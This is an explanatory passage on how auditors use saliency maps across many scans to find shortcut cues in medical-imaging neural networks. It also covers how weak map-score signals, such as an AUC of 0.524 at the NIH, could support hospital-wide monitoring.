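An auditor can look for a pattern across many scans and then test it. Zech and colleagues' maps highlighted the metal tokens in the corners of films, and DeGrave and colleagues followed up their maps by swapping the laterality markers. A systematic bias like the one in Jabbour and colleagues' study might also show up across hundreds of patients, but the study did not test this, and each clinician was meant to see only three biased predictions. Auditors can also be misled, because a map may highlight a conspicuous cue that the network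 hardly uses, as in Clark and colleagues' watermark experiment.

Having many scans also makes weak signals easier to detect. At the NIH, the transformer's map score had an AUC of 0.524 for separating true from false positives. Chapagai and colleagues could distinguish this from guessing because they had 9,603 findings, but for a single patient the score is barely better than guessing. They suggest that a hospital could monitor changes in map scores across all its patients. A change would be a reason to check the network's accuracy on labelled local scans, because the direction of the change doesn't show whether the predictions have become better or worse.
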